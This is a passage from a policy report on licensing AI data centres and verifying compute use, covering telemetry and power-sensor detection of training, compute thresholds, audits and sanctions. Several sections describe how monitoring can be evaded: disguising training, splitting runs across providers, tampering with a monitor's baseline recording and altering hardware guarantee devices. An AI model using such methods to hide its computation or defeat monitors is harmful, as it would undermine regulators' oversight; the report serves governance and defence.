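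Software can do this sorting. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, without slowing the chips. It used nine readings from Nvidia chips, taken one second apart, which included power, temperature and memory use. The data covered 1,404 runs of different workloads. The program's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the best-disguised training.

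It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the workloads that were not training. At that rate, a provider that tested 1,000 tenants once each, none of them training, would wrongly flag about 30. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if providers have to report every suspicion to a regulator. A provider should therefore respond to a flag by asking the customer about it first.

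These readings help a provider check a tenant. They are much weaker evidence about a company that runs its own site, because its engineers control the software that collects the readings and could replace them with old ones.

### Counting the computation

The amount of computation is easier to establish than its purpose. Suppose a tenant uses 10,000 accelerators for 100 days and each sustains 400 trillion operations per second:

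10,000 × (4 × 10^14 operations per second) × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the legal thresholds that such a figure might cross. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26. If the tenant used all its computing power to train one model, the provider would send its warnings after about 14 and 23 days, and the model would pass the EU threshold after 29 days. It would take 289 days to reach California's threshold.

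The provider knows the chip-hours but not how efficiently the tenant used them. If each of 10,000 chips can do at most 10^15 operations per second, the tenant cannot have done more than 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is below California's threshold of 10^26, whatever the tenant was doing. The provider still cannot tell whether a training run crossed the EU threshold of 10^25, because developers also use computation for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim put the total at two to four times the training run itself. If the tenant achieved 40% of the chips' maximum speed and the total was four times the training run, the final run would have used about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold.

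The tenant could also hide the run by splitting it among four providers and renting 2,500 accelerators from each. Each provider would count about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, and none would have a reason to report it. The law would still apply to the finished model, but no single set of records would show the breach. Similarly, when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime.

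*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that training methods that need less communication make splitting a training run significantly more feasible, though it is uncertain how often developers will try. The strongest sceptical argument in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about how much cloud providers could detect. But Rahman and Tajdari point out that such detection depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines, so a developer that both split and disguised its work would be much harder to find.

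Providers could compare customer lists, but US competition law may restrict that. Egan and Heim mention a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. It may be simpler for every licensed site to report to the regulator, which can add up each customer's use across sites. The reports would have to start well below the legal threshold. If providers reported every customer above 10^24 operations, the tenant in the example would have to use at least 35 providers to avoid being reported. Rahman also recommends registering clusters by the memory of their accelerators as well as their speed, to make it harder to assemble a training run from small unregistered sites.

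### Proving that the declared work is what ran

Most research on verification assumes a treaty between rival states, but a regulator could use the same methods to check compliance with a licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification at a known data centre into checking that the declared work happened as described and checking that the site did no other work.

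A site with 10,000 accelerators has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million at the speed in the example. The operator therefore has to account for at least 71% of the chip-hours to show that the remainder was too small for such a run, and for more if a hidden run could use the chips more efficiently. With 100,000 accelerators, the minimum share rises to 97%.

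| Method | What it can prove | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the chips | Which software ran, with traces of the work | Basic features exist; secure versions may need new chips | Possibly code, data and weights, unless the analysis is confidential |
| Network taps | That traffic matches the declared work | Designs | Traffic, or only fingerprints of it |
| Re-running samples | That the declared work gives the declared results | Needs a cluster that both sides trust | Code, data and weights, inside that cluster |
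| Power sensors | That a chip's activity resembles the declared work | Small trials and simulations | Patterns of use, and perhaps more |
| Inspections and interviews | That the chips are where the operator says; possibly that staff know of no secret work | Available now | The site's layout and what staff know |

Reports from the chips could give the most detail. They build on attestation and have the same weaknesses, but the chip also logs traces of its work for later analysis.

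Network taps are separate devices, so engineers could add them to existing sites. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. The device makes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves.
2. The regulator receives only the hashes, which do not reveal the content.
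3. Later, the regulator picks some hashes at random and asks for the original data.
4. The operator sends the data to a protected facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and the declared work.

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site had. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The tap is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret training out of the building, and would not detect the training itself.

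Re-running samples means repeating part of a run to check it. The tenant hands over the code, the data and a saved checkpoint, and a second cluster runs from there to test whether it reaches the next checkpoint. Small differences between machines complicate the comparison, and a dishonest tenant might choose data designed to pass the test. The second cluster also has to satisfy both the regulator and a developer afraid of theft, which Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as very difficult.

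Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras, though neither shows what a chip is calculating. Scher and Thiergart think that more physical access can often make up for missing technical methods. Whistleblowers could also help, since a secret 100-day run on 10,000 accelerators would need accomplices. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices are involved and how loyal they remain.

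### Trials of power sensors in 2026

Researchers have made most progress with sensors that measure the electricity a chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads on it. A program that had not seen the models before could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. Disguising the training in four different ways slowed it by 28% to 69%. The program detected three of the disguised versions at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time until the researchers added a special rule.

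*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier first records the chip doing the permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. In a trial, also on one H200, the monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. For 10,000 accelerators, that rate would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from, but even a hundredth of that rate would leave investigators with about 270 false alarms a day. The method also depends on nobody tampering with the first recording. When Kimpson mixed a small amount of training into it, the monitor could miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. An inspector would therefore have to control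 the machine while making the recording.

A meter for the whole site would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. During training, the accelerators calculate together and then pause to exchange gradients about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated using a meter to detect this pattern. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it still detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise. In small experiments, models trained with that disguise needed roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same performance.

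These results are promising, but no one has yet tested the method at a real data centre. Other computing work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the meter. Equipment that smooths a site's power demand to protect the grid might hide the rhythm, so the meter should be installed between that equipment and the accelerators.

Power readings are a poor guide to the amount of computation. The energy a calculation needs depends on the numbers involved and how the chip represents them, so the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) took measurements on an older Nvidia chip and found that, in the worst case, hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity could go undetected by a power meter. If the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions,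 the amount that could be hidden fell to about 6% of capacity at best. That would be roughly half the EU threshold at the example site, and roughly five times the threshold at a site ten times as large.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes attaching a small second processor to each accelerator. This guarantee processor, housed in an enclosure that protects it from tampering, would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules. Its design would be public so that operators could look for hidden surveillance. It could show a regulator whether the accelerator had followed the rules without revealing the model or the data. The guarantees are flexible because an agreed group of parties could update the rules.

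The device could either report how the computers are used or enforce limits on their use. Suppose the law forbids training above 10^25 operations without approval. A reporting device would count the operations and send the regulator a signed total. An enforcing device would stop the accelerators at the limit unless it had received the approval. An enforcing device is more precise than an off-switch that stops all work on a chip, but a counting error could halt a lawful training run, whereas the same error in a report would only have to be explained to the regulator.

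Enforcement also needs stronger physical protection than reporting does. Reporting only requires that nobody can open many enclosures without leaving a trace, because the regulator can then investigate. A trace would not stop a company willing to break the law openly, so an enforcing enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can bypass the rules. It would also have to let technicians make routine repairs without destroying expensive chips.

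Petrie and Aarne wanted the devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. If manufacturers built the technology into new chips, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones from frontier work. Adding devices to existing accelerators would be faster, but those devices would be easier to defeat. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an extra 5% on the cost of a data centre if a regulation required it. Five per cent of the cost of Oracle's chips at Abilene alone would be $2 billion.

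Someone would also have to check that the guarantee processors were genuine. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be less than 10%. This rate of testing may be good enough against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but a single altered device could be enough to steal a model.

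### Trade secrets, privacy and surveillance

Even simple records can be sensitive. If they show that a developer has suddenly doubled the number of accelerators it uses, a rival who sees them could guess when the developer's next model will appear. The risk is greatest where the provider is a rival, as at Colossus 1. A licence for such a site should let the tenant send detailed declarations straight to the regulator and have the provider report only chip-hours, which it already knows from billing the tenant.

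Identity checks that applied only at frontier scale would affect a small number of large companies. If the threshold were much lower, such as the roughly 100 chips in ControlAI's proposal, universities and small firms would have to hand over the home addresses and identity documents of the people who run them. A hostile government could use a register of these details to find out who was doing research it disliked.

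Some verification methods would also affect the public. Whoever operates Cankaya and colleagues' network tap would have to store all traffic entering or leaving the site for as long as the rules required. At a site that runs a chatbot, this would include millions of private conversations. The regulator would see only hashes and the results of checks, but the archive would be an obvious target for hackers and for police with a warrant. Limiting this method to training sites, where little traffic comes from the public, would be safer.

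Power sensors never read any data, but they may still expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals revealed a model's design and even its weights. A regulator could reduce this danger by limiting how fast the sensors record. Gargiulo and Kulp's own program mostly didn't need very fast readings, since it worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements.

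As general safeguards, Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, doing the analysis in confidential systems, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Aarne and Petrie add that a basic set of rules could protect users from later changes, much like a bill of rights.

The limit on scale is the most dependable of these safeguards because it needs no new technology. However, a later government could lower it, and would have reason to if dangerous models became cheaper to train. Confidential analysis could protect secrets at any scale, but much of the equipment is still being designed. Identity checks and chip-hour records are easy to justify now because they add little to what large providers already collect. Full verification is harder to justify outside the few sites where a secret training run would be most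 dangerous.

### Applying the duties to inference

All these methods work best on large training runs. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, and Scher and Thiergart consider inference difficult to monitor because that requires knowing about every copy of the model.

A single harmful answer takes too little computation for any threshold based on computation to catch. A model with a trillion parameters performs roughly 2 trillion operations per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. One accelerator running at the speed in the earlier example could do that in 50 seconds.

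Investigators also can't tell harmful inference from other inference without reading the text it produced. After the hypothetical attack on hospital networks described earlier, an identity check would give them the tenant's name, and a power sensor would confirm only that the job was inference. Even a perfect re-run would prove only that the declared model had produced the text.

Verification can still show which model a site is running. A regulator could re-run a sample of requests to check that a tenant used the approved version, with its safety filters on. Thieves who rented a site to run stolen weights would have to declare a model and hand over a copy for the re-runs. The original developer might recognise the copy, though the thieves could alter the weights to make this harder.

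A licence could also make it difficult to turn an inference site into a training site. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the accelerators into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the gradients of an ordinary training run. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this protection. Reinforcement learning is also harder to block this way, because much of it consists of the model generating attempts at a task, which is inference.

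The company that runs the AI gateway can best judge what people are asking a model to do, since the gateway already filters requests. A licence could require the tenant to monitor use at the gateway and the data centre operator to confirm, without reading the conversations, that the monitoring software is running. This would not cover copies of the model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping the weights inside secure data centres and monitoring those sites closely, which is possible only for models whose developers have not published the weights.

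## How a regulator would check compliance

Inspectors have to follow a data centre project from the first drawings and keep returning after the site opens. If they first visited on opening day, they could not check every licence requirement, because some features, such as the radio shielding, would already be sealed inside the walls.

### From the first drawings to renewal

The US government already approves rooms for secret intelligence in stages. Under ODNI's rules, the accrediting official approves the design concept, the final design and the construction security plan before building starts. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) says final accreditation typically requires a series of approvals. The US Navy's construction command (NAVFAC, 2022) says a facility cannot operate without final accreditation.

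Suppose a company applies to build a 100-megawatt site where one tenant will train a frontier model and another will run a model that helps hospitals read scans. At the design stage, the regulator can still require changes to the location, the pipe and cable routes, and the layout of the tenants' halls, as well as separate management networks for the tenants' servers. An engineer can add separate networks to the plans in a few days, whereas rewiring a working site could interrupt both tenants for weeks.

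During construction, inspectors need to see anything the builders are about to cover. In one of ODNI's suggested walls, the foil that blocks radio waves goes between a layer of plywood and a layer of plasterboard, so nobody can see a tear in it once the plasterboard is up. Engineers can still test the finished wall with a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, but if the wall fails, they may have to cut it open to find the gap. The test would also miss a hidden microphone that was switched off. Inspectors should also check materials before builders install them. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* explains that everything for a secure room, from bags of screws to air handlers, must stay in secure storage after inspection or approval.

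The regulator's own staff do not have to be at the construction site every day. According to the engineer Foerschler, the owner's site security manager on intelligence projects normally inspects the work as it progresses and reports to the government's official. ODNI gives the manager three business days to report a departure from the security plan. A crew could close a wall over the shielding in that time, so a licence should forbid covering any shielding until an inspector has approved it.

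Disruptive tests are best done in the weeks between completion and opening, when the site holds no real weights and no patients depend on it. Testers can cut the power, overload the gateway and try to steal a dummy model (a file of random numbers as large as the real one). They can also give a mock attacker full control of the software in a weight enclave to see whether the outbound limit holds, which would be too dangerous once the enclave held a frontier model. If the site passes, the regulator could let it run an older model for a few months before the frontier weights arrive.

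Some faults appear only once a data centre is operating. Staff prop doors open, forget to cancel old accounts and add temporary connections that nobody removes. The regulator needs unannounced visits, incident reports and access to the logs to find these faults.

Engineers should repeat the radio tests when the licence comes up for renewal, because repairs may have left new holes in the shielding. Even an undamaged building may no longer be secure enough, because attackers may have improved or the tenant may want to train a more capable model. The regulator should therefore repeat the attempted theft with current methods instead of only confirming that the original equipment still works.

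### Lessons from other industries

In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how the United States enforces security rules in other industries. They compared seven sets of rules, reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few worked at AI companies at the time. They found too little public data to say which rules led to the best security, so the study is a better guide to making companies comply than to stopping attackers.

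Some researchers have concluded that a regulatory regime needs four elements: clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, a way to enforce it, and an institution with enough authority, money and expertise. When one of these is weak, fewer companies comply.

Of the cases compared, nuclear regulation is the closest to facility licensing, because nobody may operate a reactor without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can change, suspend or revoke that licence. Operators must report performance figures and security incidents, and the commission concentrates its inspections on those with repeated or serious problems.

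The rules for chemical plants applied only to sites that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. They set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and each plant submitted its own plan for meeting them, which officials reviewed. This flexibility is useful when sites differ. A university, for example, can lock the building where it keeps its chemicals but can hardly fence off the whole campus. However, the government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for the plants for more than a decade, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023. An AI law with a similar expiry date could leave regulators without powers just as models became more dangerous.

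Health care shows what happens when a regulator has too few people. The privacy and security rules for patient records cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the government had only 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000 organisations. In the early years it relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon had also let defence contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some did not even use multi-factor login, and many contractors now need an outside assessment.

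A facility regulator would have far fewer places to visit. If a country had 30 licensed sites and five specialists spent two weeks at each every quarter, the visits would take 1,200 person-weeks a year, the work of about 27 full-time inspectors. That number is manageable, but the inspectors would have to be very good.

Mitch and colleagues describe four options for AI rather than recommending a single system. The strictest is a law that would give a Commerce Department agency power over developers of high-risk models. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to submit security plans, accept regular inspections and let government teams try to break in. The second is an authorisation, which might last two years, for developers whose models federal agencies use. The third is certification by an industry consortium, and the fourth is voluntary cooperation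 with the government.

According to one study, strict government rules may be justified if policymakers expect AI to cause catastrophic harm, and milder options may be enough otherwise. The main argument for licensing data centres is that a theft could do enormous damage to outsiders, so anyone who accepts it has reason to prefer strict rules. But the study deals with developers, and a law on data centres would have to extend the same inspections to companies like Crusoe.

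### What each kind of evidence can show

An operator could submit a thousand pages of procedures that nobody follows. Each kind of evidence leaves something out, so a regulator needs several.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The operator has a plan, and who is responsible for it | Whether anyone follows the plan |
| Interviews | Whether staff understand their duties; sometimes, problems that managers left out | What staff hide or have not noticed |
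| Inspection | A lock, wall or filter exists and works today | Whether it will work next month |
| Penetration test | A particular way in exists | That there is no other way in |
| Live exercise | How quickly people notice and respond | How they would handle an attack that nobody thought to rehearse |
| Continuous technical proof | Which software the machines are running, day and night | Whether that software has hidden flaws, or whether a guard has taken a bribe |

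Interviews are more useful if staff can also report problems in confidence. Mitch and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and treating their reports as a reason to inspect.

Automated tests can give false confidence. Companies that handle payment cards use automated tools to scan their networks for weaknesses. Independent evaluations found that some of the tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Before relying on its tools, a regulator should therefore test them on a system with deliberate flaws.

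A perfect inspection also goes out of date quickly. RAND's SL3 standard has 262 controls. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all of them are working at a given moment is:

0.99^262 ≈ 7%

The site could pass every check during inspection week and still have two or three controls out of order on an average day. Overlapping defences therefore matter, as does continuous monitoring of the controls that protect the weights most directly.

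Penetration tests are the closest check to a real attack, but they are much smaller. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, once spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences while imitating a foreign state. Commercial tests usually last two or three months. Ten people working for eight months would put in less than 7 person-years. The attacker in the SL5 standard is equivalent to 1,000 experts, who would put in 2,000 person-years over two years, about 300 times as much. Those experts might also know of software flaws that no public researcher has found. Testers can prove that a site has a weakness by getting in, but if they fail, a state could still succeed.

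A checklist can cover only the attacks that the people who write it know about. The Foundation for American Innovation found gaps in most data centre standards, one of which is radio emissions. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that very specific rules encourage companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about security, although one security manager found such rules easier to follow.

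A checklist is still useful because it removes the easy ways in, so an attacker has to spend more time and use up valuable secret attack methods. But a licence should state which attacks testers tried and when, and not describe the site as safe from foreign states.

### Who should do the checking

The SL5 standard leaves the final decision to the organisation. Thiergart replaces the accrediting official required by the government's rules for intelligence rooms with the organisation's chief security officer or site security manager. ODNI separates the roles, with the site manager inspecting the work and the accrediting official approving it. If the operator's own security officer had the official's power to accept non-standard designs, the operator could approve its own exceptions.

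Self-accreditation would be a poor basis for a licence, though it makes sense in a voluntary standard, where no outside authority exists to accredit sites. A security officer who refused to approve a site like Abilene would leave chips idle at a cost of about $27 million a day, and would have to explain this to the executives who set the officer's salary. Experience with hospitals and defence contractors suggests that companies often overrate their own security even when less money is at stake.

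Private auditors are more independent, but they have their own conflicts of interest. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues that independent experts should take part in large AI projects from design through operation, checking continuously rather than periodically. The consultancy sells this service, and it is the Commerce Department's approved security consultant for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university that received American chips under an export licence. The paper discloses this interest and says policymakers should decide how to control such conflicts.

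Continuous checking is a good idea, but an adviser who helps design a site should not later judge whether the design works, so a licence could require different firms for the two jobs. The regulator should also choose the auditor and collect the audit fee from the operator, because an auditor that depends on the operator for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. RAND's option for federal suppliers is weaker on this point because it lets the developer choose from a list of accredited assessors.

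Government inspectors can use information that private auditors cannot. Some official testing teams, for example, use secret intelligence to imitate the methods of China and Russia. But government inspectors have conflicts of interest too, such as when the same government has promised voters that a data centre will bring jobs. They are also in short supply. CISA lost some of its testers in the government cuts of early 2025, and Mitch and colleagues report staffing problems at the Pentagon's teams and high demand for their work.

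Private firms also have trouble finding qualified people. Alvarez & Marsal considers talent the main constraint, because few people understand export rules, AI security and cloud engineering together. It expects a large AI project starting from scratch to take 12 to 36 months to run at scale with verified security. If every country introduced licences at once, the same few experts would be in demand everywhere.

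The regulator could save the scarcest experts for the hardest work. The operator's security manager would check doors and accounts every day, and auditors chosen by the regulator would test the routine controls. A government team would test security by attempting a theft before opening and at renewal. The regulator would make the final decision itself and would have the right to see all the evidence, not just the auditors' summary.

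### Keeping audit reports from attackers

A thorough audit report could help an intruder break into the building, because it might record which camera has a blind spot, which firmware is out of date and how long the guards took to arrive. ODNI requires builders to protect construction plans for this reason, and audit reports need at least as much protection.

The danger grows when one organisation holds reports on many sites. Under RAND's strictest option, developers would regularly send network scan results to the regulator. A spy who broke into the regulator could then read a list of weaknesses at every major AI company. Similarly, a spy who broke into an auditor with ten clients could read about the weaknesses of all ten.

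It would be safer to keep the full report in a red zone at the site, where inspectors could read it. The regulator would need to hold centrally only the result, the deadline for each repair and a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, so that the operator could not change the report undetected. Inspectors would have to travel more, and the regulator would find it harder to spot flaws shared by several sites. To look for shared flaws, it could ask each site whether it used a particular product, without collecting the rest of the report.

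Secrecy can hide the failures of a careless operator or a weak regulator. RAND's strictest option includes public lists of companies that fail to comply, which may describe the violation and whether the company has fixed it. Publishing a weakness before it is fixed would help thieves. The regulator could instead publish the failure once the repair is complete, and give a legislative committee confidential access in the meantime. If an operator never makes the repair, the model weights should be removed from the site before the details become public.

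### Sanctions at a site that hospitals use

Mitch and colleagues found that regulators use heavy penalties sparingly and usually give companies a chance to fix the problem first. Their strictest option starts with a correction plan, which might allow 90 days for moderate problems and 30 for critical ones. Fines and suspension follow if the company does not comply. A facility regulator could use more steps:

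| Sanction | When to use it | Effect on the hospital service |
|---|---|---|
| Correction order | Missing records or a faulty camera | None |
| Fine | A missed deadline or a late incident report | None, if the operator can pay |
| Ban on new customers or stronger models | Repeated failures | Existing service continues |
| Suspension of training | Frontier weights at serious risk | Continues, if its systems are separate |
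| Suspension of the whole site | An intruder could control the building or alter any model | Moves elsewhere or stops |
| Loss of the licence | Deliberate deception, or refusal to make repairs | Ends once hospitals have moved |

Suppose government testers try to break into the 100-megawatt site unannounced. They find that a former contractor's password still works and gives them access to both tenants' management networks. They could have copied the frontier model and altered the model that reads scans.

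Thirty days would be far too long to leave this open. The regulator should order the operator to cancel the password, pause training and cut the training halls' outside connections that day. The hospital service is a harder decision. If someone has already altered the model, it might miss tumours, so leaving it on may not be the cautious choice. Engineers should first compare the model's weights and software with a trusted copy. If they match, the service could continue under close watch while doctors check more of the scans themselves. Otherwise, the hospitals should stop using it immediately.

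Suppose that a month later the operator has closed this hole but still has no reliable way to cancel old passwords. A fine may do little to make it fix this. In RAND's example, penalties for critical violations start at $10 million and might rise by $5 million a day, with a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. An operator with $1 billion in revenue would reach the cap after two days, and further delay would not increase the fine. Keeping the training halls closed would put much more pressure on the operator, because its largest tenant would be paying for idle chips and threatening to leave.

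An operator's failure may harm a tenant that has done nothing wrong. At Abilene, for example, a failure by Crusoe could idle Oracle's chips and delay OpenAI's model. Alvarez & Marsal argues that new export rules should specify how suppliers, operators, auditors and others share liability. A facility licence should do the same. Otherwise the operator might resist an expensive repair while its tenants paid most of the cost of the delay.

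The operator might also expect the regulator never to close a site that hospitals need, and could seek out hospital customers for that reason. The licence should therefore require the operator to reserve capacity for the hospital service at another licensed site before any patient depends on it, and to move the service there once a year as a test. If the operator ran out of money or stopped cooperating, the regulator could appoint an outside manager to keep the data halls that serve hospitals running at the operator's expense, as governments sometimes do with failing utilities.

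Without such a place, closing the site could make patients less safe. When the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies fell behind, some agencies used services without authorisation. Doctors who suddenly lost a tool they relied on might similarly paste patients' records into whatever public chatbot was available.
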